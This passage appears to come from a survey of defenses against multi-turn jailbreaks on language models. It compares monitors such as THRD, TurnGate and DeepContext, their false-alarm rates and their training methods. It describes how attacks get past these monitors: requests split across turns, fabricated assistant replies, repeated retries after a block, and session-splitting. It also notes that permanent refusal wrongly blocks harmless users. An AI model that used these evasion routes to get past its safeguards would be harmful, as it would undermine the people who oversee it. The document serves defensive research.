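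That is weak evidence because the differences are tiny. In the paper's main results, the same attack and requests produced ASRs of 0.5% and 1.0% with the history in order, so results for the unshuffled version alone vary by about 0.2 points. Without a defense, the ASR was 90.0% on Qwen and 73.0% on Llama. THRD therefore kept about 99% of its effect even with a shuffled history.

Tempest was also a poor choice for this test. Two defenses that examine each turn separately had already cut its ASR to about 3% on the same requests, which left little room for the history to improve detection. X-Teaming would be more informative, because its ASR on Llama rose from 1.6% to 26.1% when Ma and colleagues removed the history check from THRD. The history clearly helps to detect that attack, and shuffling it would show whether its order does too.

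The current message was still the best single source of information. The attack success rate was 33.3% with both the history check and the reply check removed, so judging each message alone provided about 63% of THRD's total protection.

Tracking risk across a conversation doesn't guarantee a better defense. In Gong and colleagues' comparison, two other monitors that do this, Neural Barrier Function and Temporal Context Awareness, lowered the average ASR by only eight and four points. Qwen3Guard, which screens each turn separately, lowered it by 18. It may simply have been stricter, though, because the comparison doesn't include false alarms.

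Averaging the risk of individual turns is a bad way for a monitor to combine them, because nine harmless questions can hide a dangerous tenth and the average ignores their order. *Cognitive Firewall* cites an analysis showing that averaging can't be sufficient.

Wei and colleagues studied a different question about TurnGate, which is easy to confuse with whether it needs the history. During reinforcement learning, TurnGate's original method credits each decision with its own reward and the rewards from every later turn. Wei and colleagues limited this to K later turns:

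Aᵢ = rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + rᵢ₊ₖ

Aᵢ is the credit for the decision on turn i, rᵢ is the reward on that turn, and the sum stops if the conversation ends first. With K = 0, the credit for each decision depends only on the reward from the same turn.

At TurnGate's usual blocking threshold, including more rewards from later turns generally improved results. But the monitors used different scales, so a score of 0.4 from one could mean the same as 0.5 from another. When Wei and colleagues used separate data to choose the best threshold for each monitor, the advantage almost disappeared. A version of F1 that gives partial credit for early blocks was 0.661 with current-turn rewards only and 0.664 with rewards from the full conversation. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was also nearly the same, at 0.810 and 0.809.

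This finding is about training signals. Every version of the monitor read the whole dialogue before each decision, so the experiment doesn't show that a monitor can work without earlier turns or that their order is unimportant. To test either possibility, Wei and colleagues would have to shorten or shuffle what the monitor reads. The result is also less surprising than it sounds, because Shen and colleagues had already marked the correct turn to block. Each decision therefore had its own right answer, and later rewards had little to add.

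### False alarms and persistent attackers

Monitors look better in balanced tests than they would in use, where nearly all conversations are harmless. DeepContext's published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 28 of the 800 harmless conversations, or 3.5%. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, that rate would produce about 43 false alarms for every attack caught. A company might reasonably use such an alarm to trigger a slower, more careful check, but it could hardly end the conversation each time.

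THRD's permanent refusal makes this problem worse. XSTest consists of single prompts, so the over-refusal rates don't show what happens in a long, harmless conversation. If THRD wrongly refused 1% of ordinary messages, independently of one another, 18% of 20-message conversations would contain at least one wrongful refusal. THRD would then refuse every message after that.

The rule makes the defense stronger. Without it, X-Teaming's ASR against THRD on Llama rose from 1.6% to 5.2%, because some attackers recovered after a refusal. We would expect this if the number of attempts is an important cause. But a determined attacker can open a new conversation, so the limit needs to apply across conversations.

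In a live test of TurnGate, an adaptive attacker could go back after a block and try a different question. Its attack success rate was 26% with five attempts, the smallest budget, and just under 68% with 25. A monitor that stops most individual attacks may therefore give little protection against someone who can keep trying.

The subject of the training data also affects how well TurnGate detects attacks. When Shen and colleagues trained it only on chemistry and tested it on cybersecurity, it missed 50.3% of attacks, compared with 20.8% when they trained it on cybersecurity. It seems to have learned some general features of dangerous conversations, but also much that is specific to particular subjects.

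### Training on conversations and long contexts

A company can also train the target itself to refuse across several turns. Training on single requests may not be enough, since RR's defense against harmful single requests lowered Crescendo's ASR by only ten points.

*Speak Out of Turn* (2024) made an early case for safety training on multi-turn dialogue, but described a difficulty with it. A skilled user can split a request into questions that seem almost unrelated. People can often guess where such questions are leading, but the paper argues that language models couldn't, and would need to understand context better first.

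One way to provide this is to train on the middle of the conversation as well as the end. He and colleagues used their turn-removal experiments to identify intermediate turns that had supported a successful jailbreak, wrote safer replies to them, and trained models to prefer those replies. Compared with training only on the final harmful turn, adding these turns lowered the success rate of both multi-turn and single-turn attacks, and the models kept their general abilities. The improvement against single-turn attacks suggests that the models learned more than a response to a certain sequence of turns.

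*SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) leaves the target model unchanged and trains a separate moderator model on human-labeled dialogues. When the moderator detects a harmful purpose spread over several turns, it sends a warning to the target, which then generates its own reply. The paper reports a 51.2% reduction in attack success rate.

Instructions alone require fewer resources. *TRACE* (2026) includes a standing instruction for the model to review the full conversation before every reply and consider where it is heading, whether an earlier role-play or claim of authority makes the current request more dangerous, and whether the user has repackaged a request the model already refused. The instruction also warns against refusing just because a topic is sensitive. However, an attacker with API access could replace such an instruction, as in the Dialogue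 Injection Attack.

Ackerman and Panickssery's training worked well against many-shot jailbreaking. But refusal training on long prompts probably won't help much against ordinary multi-turn attacks, which are far shorter. Such training makes more sense for AI agents, whose records can reach the lengths at which refusal becomes erratic. Tests should include harmless tasks of the same length, to distinguish a model that refuses from one that has lost track of the request.

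Training data for conversations should probably also include conversations flattened into a single prompt, fabricated replies and shuffled turns. Otherwise a model could learn to refuse an attack in one format and remain vulnerable to it in another.

### Defenses that help whatever the cause

Screening replies before the user receives them is the defense that depends least on which explanation is correct. A jailbreak may work through order, length, false replies or persistence, but it normally ends with the target model writing something it shouldn't. The Constitutional Classifiers prototype, which red-teamers never fully broke, screened both requests and replies.

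A guard should check the reply together with the conversation, because a short answer can be harmless after one question and dangerous after another. In the library example, "the nephew" looks harmless without the reader's question, "Who did it?" Checking the whole exchange also covers flattened attacks, because the final answer is much the same whether the questions came in one message or five. Coded replies remain a problem because the guard must be capable enough to interpret them.

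Limits on attempts also help against almost any attack that doesn't succeed on the first try. Defenders need a way to recognize that several conversations belong to the same attacker, but they don't need a theory about the target. The main drawback is that the limits also restrict harmless users who trigger them by mistake, so a temporary restriction may be better than a permanent one.

Safety training that covers many arrangements of the same content also belongs in this group. By contrast, verifying histories helps only to the extent that false assistant turns matter, and long-context training helps only to the extent that length matters. D-Judge depends on the attacker trusting an automated judge. These defenses are still worth adding where they add little overhead. Gong and colleagues found, for instance, that combining D-Judge with Circuit Breakers, the method behind RR, protected better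 than either alone.

Session-splitting attacks escape nearly all of these measures because each conversation is harmless by itself. A company could catch them only by linking conversations across days or accounts, which would mean keeping and analyzing much more of what its ordinary users write.
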